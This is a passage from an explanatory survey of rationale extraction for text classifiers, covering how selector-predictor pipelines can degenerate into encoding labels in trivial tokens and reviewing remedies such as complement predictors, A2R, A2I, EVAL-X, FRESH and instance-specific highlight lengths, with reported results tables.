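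A code can even incur a smaller penalty than the evidence. With penalty weights in the range of the 2016 beer experiment (λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006), highlighting one comma in the middle of a review adds a penalty of 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, while highlighting two separate adjectives adds 0.0030. If the predictor is right in both cases, training favours the comma.

The code works only if the selector can classify texts accurately and the predictor learns the same code, which is why joint training matters. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tests whether the 2016 model does anything similar, training it on the sentences about appearance from beer reviews and penalising highlights that contain more than 20 per cent of the words or more than three separate pieces. The model tended to select colour words, which open most of these descriptions. For a beer with "a huge tan head" and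 "thick lacing", it highlighted only the dark-brown and black colour. Its accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 per cent for a model that read the full text.

The team suspects that the selector used some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". This is plausible but unproven, because colour may also be weak evidence of how much the reviewer liked the beer's appearance.

### Penalising evidence left outside the highlight

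The remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If the highlight is only a comma, this is easy, because all the real evidence is still there. The selector's training cost therefore gains a penalty:

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin the designers choose. The penalty is zero only when the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h.

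Suppose h = 0.5 and the predictor's loss is 0. If the selector highlights a comma, "superb" and "wonderful" remain in the complement, so the complement predictor might have a loss of only 0.05, and the penalty would be 0.45. If the selector highlights both adjectives, the complement predictor can only guess, so its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and the penalty is 0.

The team also tested a label-aware selector. An ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives this prediction as an extra input. This should help the selector find relevant words, but it also makes a code for signaling the label easier to learn, since the selector no longer has to work out the label itself.

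The table shows results on two versions of the beer data. The full reviews discuss several aspects, and precision is the share of selected words that people had marked as about appearance. The shorter texts contain only the sentences about appearance. For these, the last column shows how well a separate predictor did with the words the selector left out. All figures are percentages.

| Selector | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: precision | Short texts: accuracy | Short texts: accuracy from unselected words |
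|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| 2016 model | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 model with penalty | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label-aware | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Label-aware with penalty | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The label-aware selector without the penalty gives the clearest sign of signalling the answer through the choice of words. On the short texts, its predictor was 87.0 per cent accurate, almost the same as a model that read everything (87.1). But predictions from the unselected words alone were still 85.8 per cent accurate, more than when the selector removed words at random, so the selection had left almost all the evidence in the rest of the text.

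The penalty largely fixed this problem, but it had much less effect on the 2016 model. Precision rose by only 0.4 points when the model selected 10 per cent of the text. Recall rose from 80.0 to 85.2 per cent when it selected 20 per cent, so the penalty mainly helped the selector find more of the relevant text.

Two human evaluators also tried to guess the sentiment from texts with the highlights masked. They judged the remaining text insufficient in 54.0 per cent of cases when the label-aware selector with the penalty had chosen the highlights, and in 43.5 per cent when the 2016 model had chosen them.

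The words outside the highlight still contained a lot of evidence. Accuracy from those words alone was 73.6 per cent, far above chance, partly because the highlights averaged only eight words. The penalty also doesn't prevent the selector from signalling the answer with a code. A highlight containing all the relevant adjectives and a comma would leave no evidence outside it, but the predictor could still base its answer on the comma.

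### Testing whether the other class could supply the same words

A comma is useless as evidence for "positive" because negative reviews contain commas too. Chang and colleagues train selectors by comparing words picked from positive and negative reviews. For the class "positive", one selector picks words from positive reviews, and a second picks words from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, receives the words picked by one of the selectors and estimates whether they came from a positive review. The first selector learns to pick words that make this easy, and the second learns to pick words that look as if they came from a positive review. A matching set of networks handles the class "negative".

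Suppose 95 per cent of reviews in each class contain a comma, while "superb" occurs in 20 per cent of positive reviews and 2 per cent of negative ones. If the first selector always picks commas, the second can do the same, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. If the first selector picks "superb" wherever it occurs, the second can match it only in the 2 per cent of negative reviews that contain the word. If the classes are the same size, a highlighted "superb" then comes from a positive review with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 0.91. The first selector therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class.

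Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case where a text is an unordered collection of words that occur independently of each other within each class. They conclude that their method will not suffer from degeneration, but that claim is too strong for real networks, which also process word order and may never reach the optimum the proof describes.

After training, the method can look for evidence for either class without being given the true label. On one beer review, it highlighted "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for "positive" and "really light body like water" as evidence for "negative".

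On Amazon reviews with separate comments on pros and cons, Chang and colleagues' method raised token F1 over the 2016 model from 0.295 to 0.436 for books and from 0.313 to 0.464 for electronics. On beer reviews, F1 rose slightly for appearance (0.562 to 0.599) and palate (0.475 to 0.509) but fell for smell (0.573 to 0.401). Chang and colleagues suggest that the human highlights for smell often mix praise and criticism, while their method looks for only one of these at a time. These scores measure plausibility, so they don't establish how well the method prevents the selector from encoding the answer.

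### How early selections become permanent

A pipeline can also settle on poor highlights even when the selector isn't signalling the answer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this problem interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. If the selector picks uninformative sentences early in training, the predictor learns to predict from those. A better sentence would then produce a larger error, because the predictor hasn't been trained on sentences like it, so the selector keeps picking the poor ones.

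They illustrate this with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. The table gives the loss for each combination.

| | Predictor has learned from the better sentence | Predictor has learned from the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

If the pipeline starts in the bottom right corner, changing only the selector raises the loss from 2 to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both change.

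Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks the better sentence. The first predictor's average loss is π + 20(1 − π), and the second's is 10π + 2(1 − π). If only these two predictors are available, the lowest possible loss is 2 at π = 0, rises to 7.3 at π = 2/3, and falls to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent follows decreasing loss, so it can stay stuck at π = 0.

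The same holds in general because, for any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight-line function of the selection probabilities. Taking the lowest of these lines across all predictors gives a concave curve, whose low points are at the ends. Better gradient estimators such as Gumbel-softmax don't change this shape.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor during training. The selector gives each word or sentence an attention weight. The original predictor receives only the highest-weighted text, while the added predictor receives the whole text, weighted. The selector trains on the added predictor's loss plus a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors' outputs, so it gets feedback about text outside the current highlight. After training, only the original predictor remains, so the final prediction still depends on the highlight alone.

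Yu and colleagues tested A2R by deliberately causing interlocking on beer reviews. In one test, they first trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data. That sentence usually describes appearance and almost never contains the text that people highlighted for palate. In the other test, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of the first sentence. With a probability of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8, a positive review received a comma and a negative one a full stop. Otherwise, the review received the other mark.

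The table shows the results for palate, with "first" standing for the percentage of reviews where the selector chose the first sentence.

| Test | 2016 model: accuracy (%) | First (%) | Token F1 | A2R: accuracy (%) | First (%) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 passes | 77.3 | 63.9 | 0.055 | 82.8 | 27.5 | 0.455 |
| 15 passes | 77.1 | 83.1 | 0.013 | 80.9 | 58.0 | 0.277 |
| 20 passes | 75.6 | 100.0 | 0.006 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 0.006 |
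| Punctuation, 0.7 | 83.9 | 24.3 | 0.473 | 83.5 | 18.8 | 0.501 |
| Punctuation, 0.75 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 0.006 | 82.8 | 22.0 | 0.479 |
| Punctuation, 0.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | 0.006 | 83.6 | 29.6 | 0.435 |

Accuracy is a poor way to detect this signalling. When the probability of the matching punctuation mark rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the 2016 model's token F1 fell from 0.473 to almost zero, but its accuracy fell by less than 2 points.

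A2R recovered in every punctuation test, but not when the predictor had first been trained for 20 passes on the first sentence. Removing the disagreement penalty, so that the selector trained only on soft attention, didn't help. Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor was so overtrained that its gradients were too small to correct it.

On the unaltered reviews, A2R raised token F1 from 0.510 to 0.580 for palate and from 0.659 to 0.700 for smell, but made no real difference for appearance. This pattern fits the interlocking explanation, because the 2016 model showed signs of interlocking early in training for palate and smell but not for appearance.

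### Judging highlights with a separate model

If a predictor has learned the selector's code, its accuracy won't expose the problem, because it still gives the right answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging the highlights with a separate model, EVAL-X, which estimates how likely each label is given any subset of the input. A model can learn this from randomly chosen subsets, where the choice of words carries no information about the label.

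In the punctuation example, the pipeline's predictor predicts with certainty that a review with a highlighted comma is positive. A good evaluator would give a probability of about 0.5, because commas are equally common in both classes. For "superb", with the frequencies above, it would give about 0.91. A large gap between the pipeline's confidence and the evaluator's therefore suggests that the selector is using a code. The evaluator also avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because it has learned to handle incomplete texts.

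The same paper proposes REAL-X, a method for learning to select words that make the correct label likely. *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that REAL-X produces its explanations without receiving a label, using only the input. Withholding the label would not by itself rule out a code, because a selector can infer the label from the text, as in the punctuation example.

Explanations other than highlights can have the same problem. *Have We Learned to Explain?* describes a network that reads an input and outputs the parameters of a linear model to explain it. The network could set all the word weights to zero and put the answer in the constant term.

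EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words predict the label in the data, not whether the pipeline's predictor used them. If a highlight contains "superb" and a comma that signals the label, EVAL-X will give it a good score even if the predictor doesn't use "superb".

### What readers take a highlight to mean

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a pipeline can be faithful in form while its highlights mislead people. The predictor receives only the highlighted words, but readers also assume that it uses their ordinary meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg call highlights "Trojan explanations" when they carry information in some other way. A selector could signal the answer through punctuation, the position of the highlight, the number of capital letters, or the absence of evidence for any other class.

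To test whether real pipelines leave such information in their highlights, they trained separate classifiers to predict a pipeline's decision from the mask alone, which shows the positions the selector chose but none of the words. For the 2016 model, the classifiers were right 59.7 per cent of the time on film-review sentences and 69.1 per cent on full film reviews, where chance is 50 per cent. On news items with four topics, they were right 41.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 25 per cent. The results for HardKuma were slightly higher on the sentences and the news items.

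A second test used only the highlight's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. For the 2016 model on full film reviews, accuracy was 57.8 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent using the same counts from the full text.

These results show that the predictors could have used this information, but don't prove that they did, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. The patterns could also arise without the selector signaling the answer, for example if the verdict tends to appear in a different place in positive reviews than in negative ones.

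Their other failure case, the dominant selector, is harder to notice because the highlight looks reasonable. They imagine a reviewer who is "only disappointed" that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it has also trained on human highlights, which avoid such words. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" and passes "disappointed" to the predictor. If the film were about Hawaii, the prediction would be positive. The highlight makes the error look like an innocent misreading of "disappointed" and hides the prejudice about Iran.

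Supporters of pipelines can reply that even when the selector uses a code, the predictor is still certain not to have seen the unselected words, a guarantee Yu and colleagues call "certification of exclusion". A highlight that contains only a comma also has some value as a warning, because it correctly shows that the predictor read no opinion words, whereas an attribution method might highlight "superb" for a model that relied on punctuation.

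This is a good reason not to dismiss pipelines, but in the Iran example the word "Iran" decided the outcome even though the predictor never read it. Someone who wants to be sure that a word had no influence must hide it from the selector too.

Jacovi and Goldberg's own solution, predict-select-verify, reverses the order. A predictor first answers from the full text, a selector then looks for a highlight, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from the highlight alone. The selector can't influence the answer, and accuracy doesn't fall. By contrast, the 2016 model's error rate was between 7 and 160 per cent higher than that of comparable full-text models across nine datasets. But because the predictor answers from the full text, predict-select-verify can't guarantee that the words outside the highlight played no part in the answer. The check shows only that the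 highlighted words are enough to support it.

### Correlations that selection creates

The repairs described so far treat degeneration mainly as a training failure. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace it to a statistical mistake. Let T be a trivial pattern, such as a comma, that is unrelated to the label Y in the original data:

P(Y | T) = P(Y)

The predictor trains on what the selector g has picked, not on the original data, so it learns P(Y | T, g), which can differ from P(Y | T). Selecting examples can create a correlation even when the dataset contains none.

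Suppose that early in training, the selector happens to highlight commas in 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones. The predictor starts to treat a comma as a sign of a positive review. Highlighting commas in positive reviews now lowers the loss, so the selector does it more often, and the correlation grows. Methods that remove misleading correlations from the dataset can't prevent this, because the correlation wasn't in the dataset.

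Liu and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on texts about the smell of beer. They trained a selector only to pick about 10 per cent of each text, with no reward for accurate predictions. A predictor trained on these arbitrary fragments still reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts was right only about 58 per cent of the time when given the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned trivial patterns.

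The experiment shows that a predictor can fit almost anything the selector gives it, but it is weaker evidence that selection creates correlations. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training examples. The 58 per cent may also understate the evidence in the fragments, because they differ from the full texts the model was trained on.

### Attacking the predictor to find and remove the code

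Liu and colleagues look for patterns that signal the answer by using an attacker, a second selector trained to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor has learned that a comma means "positive", the attacker can select a comma in a negative review. If the predictor relies on words like "superb", the attack is much harder, because few negative reviews contain them. A high success rate therefore suggests that the predictor relies on patterns that occur in both classes.

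The correction adds the attacker's highlights to the training data and trains the predictor to give every class the same probability for them. Training alternates between the attacker and the original pipeline. Liu and colleagues call the method A2I (Attack to Inspection and Instruction).

This could go wrong if a negative review contains real praise. The attacker might highlight "superb", and the correction would then teach the predictor that the word is neutral. Liu and colleagues show that the damage is limited. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector picks a word, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker picks it. The predictor's probability of "positive" for that word settles at

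1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This is 0.75 or more if the word is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. For "superb", which has a frequency of 0.20 in positive reviews and 0.02 in negative ones, it is 0.95.

The formula also implies that the correction weakens a code but does not necessarily erase it. If the selector picks a comma in every positive review and the attacker picks one in every negative review, the formula gives exactly 0.75. The predictor would still answer "positive", but with a loss of 0.29 instead of almost 0. Highlighting "superb" would give a loss of 0.05, so training now favors selecting real evidence.

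On the beer reviews, the attacker succeeded very often against the standard pipeline. With the correction, it succeeded around 50 per cent of the time, about as often as random answers would.

With A2I, the highlights also agreed better with those chosen by people. The table gives token F1 for the standard pipeline with and without A2I, when each selects about 10 per cent of the text.

| Dataset | Standard pipeline | With A2I |
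|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 0.488 | 0.578 |
| Beer, smell | 0.637 | 0.666 |
| Beer, palate | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Hotel, location | 0.471 | 0.517 |
| Hotel, service | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 0.316 | 0.364 |

The scores also rose by 0.009 to 0.076 in all six beer comparisons with longer highlights. A2I further improved FR, an existing method that reduces degeneration by making the selector and predictor share part of their network, though the gain on hotel location was only 0.002.

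Liu and colleagues ran each text experiment with a single random seed, arguing that chance was unlikely to explain results across so many datasets and highlight lengths. The consistent direction of the results supports this argument. But results for other pipelines have varied widely between seeds, so the smallest gains may be noise.

### Pre-trained and large language models

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 10 per cent of the text selected, FR with A2I scored lower with BERT than with small recurrent networks. Its token F1 with BERT was 0.336 for appearance, 0.405 for smell and 0.333 for palate, compared with 0.577, 0.669 and 0.626 for the recurrent versions. The comparison isn't exact, because the BERT experiments left out the reward for unbroken phrases, which favours agreement with human highlights of whole sentences. With BERT, A2I still improved on FR alone, which scored 0.264,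 0.348 and 0.309.

They also asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, to classify reviews and write out the supporting words. After fine-tuning on the labels, its token F1 on beer reviews was 0.602 for appearance, 0.598 for smell and 0.504 for palate. The standard pipeline with A2I was slightly worse on appearance but better on the other two. With two examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.157 to 0.206 on beer reviews and 0.411 to 0.516 on hotel reviews.

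These results show that a small pipeline could compete with an 8-billion-parameter model at matching human highlights, but they don't show how it would compare with the much stronger models available now. Llama also reads the full review before answering, so words outside its highlights may have affected its answer.

Another 2025 method, described by Liu and colleagues, replaces the selector's usual prediction loss with the norm, or length, of the vector in the network's final layer. The norm is meant to measure how much the network uses the selected words, rather than how well they predict the label. This removes the direct reward for signalling the answer, but the method still relies on the network having learned to respond to real evidence.

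## FRESH: training the selector and the predictor separately

When a selector and a predictor train together, they can adapt to each other and develop a code for the answer. Jain and colleagues avoid joint training with FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). They use attribution scores from an ordinary classifier to choose which words to keep, then train a second classifier to answer from those words alone. FRESH therefore combines attribution with a select-predict pipeline, and it needs neither REINFORCE nor a differentiable mask.

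### From support model to predictor

FRESH works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier, called the support model, on complete texts and their labels.
2. Apply an attribution method to the support model to score the tokens of every text.
3. Turn the scores into a snippet with a fixed rule, either top-k% selection or the highest-scoring contiguous span of the same length.
4. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the snippets and the original labels.

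A new text goes through the same scoring and selection, and the predictor answers from the snippet. The support model's own answer is not used after selection. For the invented film review, the snippet would be "superb wonderful" or "superb acting", depending on the selection rule.

Jain and colleagues tried two kinds of score, the gradient and attention in BERT. BERT puts a special token at the start of each text and classifies the text from that token's final vector. A word's attention score is the weight this token gives it in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the layer's attention heads.

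"Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction" also trained a separate model to imitate the selection rule. This didn't improve results by itself, but it made it possible to add human highlights to the training data. The highlights helped a little on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Jain and colleagues call FRESH's highlights faithful by construction because the predictor receives only those words. This holds even if the attribution scores misrepresent the support model. They could therefore use attention scores, although they consider attention heat-maps misleading as explanations.

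The guarantee applies only to the new predictor. A company that already uses a classifier can't explain the classifier's decisions by using it as the support model, since it still reads the full text and may rely on words outside the snippet. The company would have to switch to the FRESH predictor, which may give different answers.

Jain and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell why FRESH selects a particular snippet, and unclear how the predictor uses it. Not knowing why a snippet was selected matters because the selector may already have made a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two pipelines that classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One passes only the word "nice" to its predictor, and the other passes something like a summary. If a user wants to know whether the holder's sturdiness affected the decision, the word "nice" doesn't help, because the selector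 weighed the good and bad points before the predictor read anything.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this hidden sequence "predict-select-predict". FRESH is vulnerable to it because the support model learns the same task as the predictor. A selector that summarised texts without access to the task would avoid the problem, but they knew of no pipeline that had one.

Separate training removes the reward for signalling, because the predictor's success does not affect the support model's training. The predictor can still exploit accidental patterns in the snippets. Jacovi and Goldberg used a classifier to predict each pipeline's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On most datasets, the classifier was less accurate for FRESH than for the 2016 model. On full film reviews, it was right 54.2 per cent of the time for FRESH and 69.1 for the 2016 model, where chance is 50. On Evidence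 Inference, it was more accurate for FRESH, at 38.9 per cent against 33.5, where chance is 33.3.

### Accuracy from a fraction of the text

The main experiment used BERT and two related models on five English datasets. SST and AGNews contain short texts, averaging 17 and 30 tokens, and the AGNews task is to sort news items into four topics. For Evidence Inference, Jain and colleagues used only the abstracts of the medical articles. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, with the lowest and highest of five training runs in brackets. For each pipeline, it shows the best variant.

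| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | 2016 model | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) |
| AGNews | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.77 (0.18–0.78) |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) |
| Movies | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | no result |
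| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

FRESH loses only a point on Movies and MultiRC, but nine points on SST, where 20 per cent of a sentence is three or four words. Its main advantage over the 2016 model is reliability. On SST, the 2016 model's best run beat every FRESH run, but its worst did about as well as guessing. FRESH also doesn't need the search over 20 penalty-weight settings that the 2016 model needed for each dataset.

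The FRESH column shows the best of four combinations of score and selection rule. With gradients instead of attention, FRESH averaged at most 0.70 on SST, below the 2016 model. Chan and colleagues also measured lower scores for FRESH in a later comparison.

The joint pipelines may have been at a disadvantage. Jain and colleagues, like Guerreiro and Martins later, cut these pipelines' highlights to the set length at test time. They also trained only the top two layers of each BERT-type network, and they acknowledge that zeroing out word embeddings, as HardKuma does, may work badly under that restriction.

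Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) built HardKuma from LSTMs in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, and it did much better. They compared it with a BERT-based FRESH on six sets of reviews. FRESH had the higher F1 on five of them, which they attribute to its use of BERT. It is fairer to compare how far each pipeline fell below a full-text model of its own type. On SST, IMDB and Yelp reviews, FRESH lost 2.4 to 3.2 points and HardKuma lost 3.6 to 5.4. On three sets of Amazon reviews, where both kept 20 per cent of the text or just under, HardKuma lost 0.5 to 1.3 points and FRESH lost 1.7 to 4.5. Separate training is easier, but these results don't show that it always preserves more accuracy.

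### Which scores make good snippets

FRESH can use any attribution score, and Chrysostomou and Aletras tested five. The table gives macro F1 in per cent for predictors trained on top-k% snippets. The figures in brackets show the share of text kept. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

| Score | SST (20%) | IMDB (2%) | Yelp (10%) | Amazon pantry products (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
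| Full text | 90.1 | 91.1 | 96.9 | 70.2 |
| Scaled attention | 87.7 | 87.9 | 94.0 | 67.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 84.4 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 81.1 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.8 | 59.7 | 71.9 | 48.7 |
| Input times gradient | 76.3 | 59.8 | 70.5 | 48.6 |

Integrated gradients performs no better here than input-times-gradient, within a point or two. Bastings and colleagues found the same on BERT with planted shortcuts. Both studies used a baseline of zero embeddings.

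Scaled attention was the most faithful to the support model and produced the best snippets in all six datasets, but among the other scoring methods, greater faithfulness did not reliably go with better snippets. On the pantry reviews, DeepLIFT had a comprehensiveness of 0.15, worse than the 0.20 of random scores, and its sufficiency was also worse than random. Yet a predictor trained on its snippets was within 0.1 points of the best. Across all datasets and test conditions, only 4 of 36 correlations between a faithfulness measure and FRESH's F1 were statistically significant, though each correlation was based on only five scores.

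A FRESH predictor's accuracy is poor evidence that the attribution method explains the support model. The predictor can be accurate when the selected words are informative about the label, even if the support model didn't rely on them.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also applied the pipelines to reviews from other sources without retraining. With scaled attention, a FRESH pipeline trained on SST scored 88.1 on Yelp, about the same as a full-text model (87.9). A pipeline trained on Yelp with the same method scored 59.3 on SST, while the full-text model reached 86.8. They conclude that FRESH can match full-text models on new kinds of text, but that this depends heavily on the attribution score used to select the rationale.

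Changing how the support model is trained may also help. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) combines robustness training with training guided by explanations. There, FRESH with DeepLIFT scored 97.1 on Yelp, slightly above the full-text model's 96.9.

### What people can do with the snippets

Jain and colleagues also had people do the predictor's task. They took 100 test texts each from Movies and MultiRC and showed every highlight to three crowd workers, who chose a label and rated how easy the text was to read, from 1 to 5. For MultiRC, the workers judged whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. Jain and colleagues calculated accuracy from the majority label.

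| Highlight | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |
| 2016 model, contiguous | 0.88 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 3.63 |
| 2016 model, scattered | 0.84 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.19 |
| Random, contiguous | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
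| Random, scattered | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.39 |

People find unbroken text easier to read. On the Movies dataset, random unbroken passages were nearly as readable as human highlights. People classified 84 of the 100 reviews correctly from these random passages, and only eight more from FRESH's contiguous highlights. Thirty per cent of a film review is over 200 words, so almost any passage of that length contains some sign of the reviewer's opinion.

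Movies is therefore an easy test of whether a method finds the right words. Jain and colleagues did not report results for a predictor trained on random passages, so it is unclear how much of FRESH's F1 of 0.94 comes from good selection.

MultiRC is a harder test because the answer depends on particular sentences. FRESH's contiguous highlights beat random passages by only four texts, and always giving the more common answer would be right for about 57 per cent of the test set. People scored 0.87 with human highlights, so the passages contained the evidence and FRESH often failed to select it. FRESH's predictor nearly matched the full-text model partly because the full-text model was weak.

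### How much text to keep

The most important design choice in FRESH is how much of the text to keep, because this affects how much evidence the predictor and the reader receive. Jain and colleagues kept the average share of the text that human annotators had highlighted, rounded to the nearest ten per cent, or 20 per cent for datasets without human highlights.

The result of this rule depends on which annotations one uses. Human highlights cover 9 per cent of the text in the Movies training set and 31 per cent in the test set. Jain and colleagues used 30 per cent, which is about 240 tokens of an average test review. Using the training set, they would have chosen 10 per cent, or about 80 tokens. The share highlighted also varies widely between reviews, and the longest human highlight in the test set covers 91 per cent of its review.

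In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a text people need to see to judge it. They built LimitedInk, a jointly trained pipeline that produces highlights of a chosen length, and asked crowd workers to judge 100 film reviews from highlights covering 10 to 50 per cent of the words. No worker saw the same review twice.

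When people saw only 10 per cent of the text, they did no better with LimitedInk's highlights than with random words (an accuracy of 0.61 against 0.63). For negative reviews, their F1 score with the highlights rose to 0.75 at 30 per cent of the text and 0.80 at 40 per cent, then levelled off at 0.78. The corresponding scores with random words were 0.66, 0.70 and 0.70. Shen and colleagues conclude that the common preference for the shortest possible highlight is mistaken. They tested only one dataset and one pipeline, but their result is a good reason not to choose the highlight length solely by how well the predictor performs.

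### Choosing the length for each text

Jain and colleagues also tried letting snippet length vary by setting one budget for the whole dataset. Texts with many high-scoring words received longer snippets, and every text was guaranteed a minimum. They report no significant difference from keeping the same percentage of each text, but in their detailed results for contiguous spans, the shared budget gave significantly lower F1 in five of ten comparisons, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. One possible reason is that scores from different texts are not comparable. Attention weights, for example, add up to one within each text, so words in short texts tend to get higher weights.

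Comparing highlights only within a single text avoids this problem. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, remove the top-scoring word, then the top two, and so on up to a fixed limit. They measure how much each removal changes the task model's output and keep the highlight length with the largest change.

In the invented review, removing "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.02, and removing both "superb" and "wonderful" lowers it by 0.45. Suppose removing "fly" as well as these two lowers it by 0.43. The method then keeps two words, because removing two gives the largest drop. It can choose between scoring methods, and between scattered words and a contiguous span, in the same way.

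They tested the method on four datasets, letting it choose from six scoring methods. The table shows comprehensiveness and sufficiency for scattered words, except in the last row, where the method also chose between scattered words and spans. Both measures are rescaled so that higher is better. The first two rows use the scoring method that did best on each dataset.

| Chosen for each text | Comprehensiveness: SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | MultiRC | Sufficiency: SST | AGNews | Evidence Inference | MultiRC |
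|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Length | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Scoring method | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Length, scoring method and type | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Most of the gain in comprehensiveness comes from choosing the scoring method. Choosing only the length changes comprehensiveness by at most 0.04 and lowers sufficiency on every dataset, though it also shortens the highlights, for example from an average of 20 per cent of the text to 15 on MultiRC. The gains in comprehensiveness are also partly expected, because the method picks the highlight whose removal changes the output most, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures.

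Someone must still set the method's upper limit on highlight length by hand. When Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled this limit, the average highlight length roughly doubled, from 15.0 to 29.3 per cent on MultiRC and from 7.5 to 14.7 per cent on Evidence Inference. Removing more words usually changes the output more, so the chosen length tends to follow the limit. A limit that is too low can also cut off the evidence. In the SST sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed length of 20 per cent selected only "incredibly", while their method with a limit of 40 per cent selected "incredibly dull".

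These highlights explain the full-text model, and Chrysostomou and Aletras did not train a FRESH predictor on them. Training one might bring back one kind of signalling. If positive reviews tended to receive longer snippets than negative ones, the predictor could learn to answer from the length. This is harder when every snippet is the same percentage of its text.

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) select every word that scores higher than both its neighbours and the sentence's average, with no upper limit on the number of words. On e-SNLI sentence pairs, this selected an average of 4.5 words with a Shapley-based method and 7.3 with integrated gradients, while people had marked about 4. The two gradient methods that gained most agreed with other attribution methods more than when a very small fixed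 number of words was selected, but no more than when the fixed number was above five.

A follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), argues that agreement is a poor guide to highlight length, because longer highlights overlap more even when the extra words are unimportant. Selecting peaks also tends to make highlights harder to read. A word next to a higher-scoring one can never be a peak, so the rule breaks up the phrases that people in Jain and colleagues' study found easiest to read.

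## UNIREX: an extractor trained for all three requirements

FRESH trains two classifiers, but a fixed formula still scores the words and a fixed rule still selects them. Chan and colleagues argue that heuristics like these stop both attribution algorithms and select-predict pipelines from being faithful, plausible and accurate at once.

UNIREX (Unified Learning Framework for Rationale Extraction) replaces the attribution formula with a learned extractor, a trained model that scores the tokens while the task model still reads the whole text. The experiments support UNIREX well on plausibility and partly on task performance, but the evidence on faithfulness is much weaker.

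### Two halfway methods

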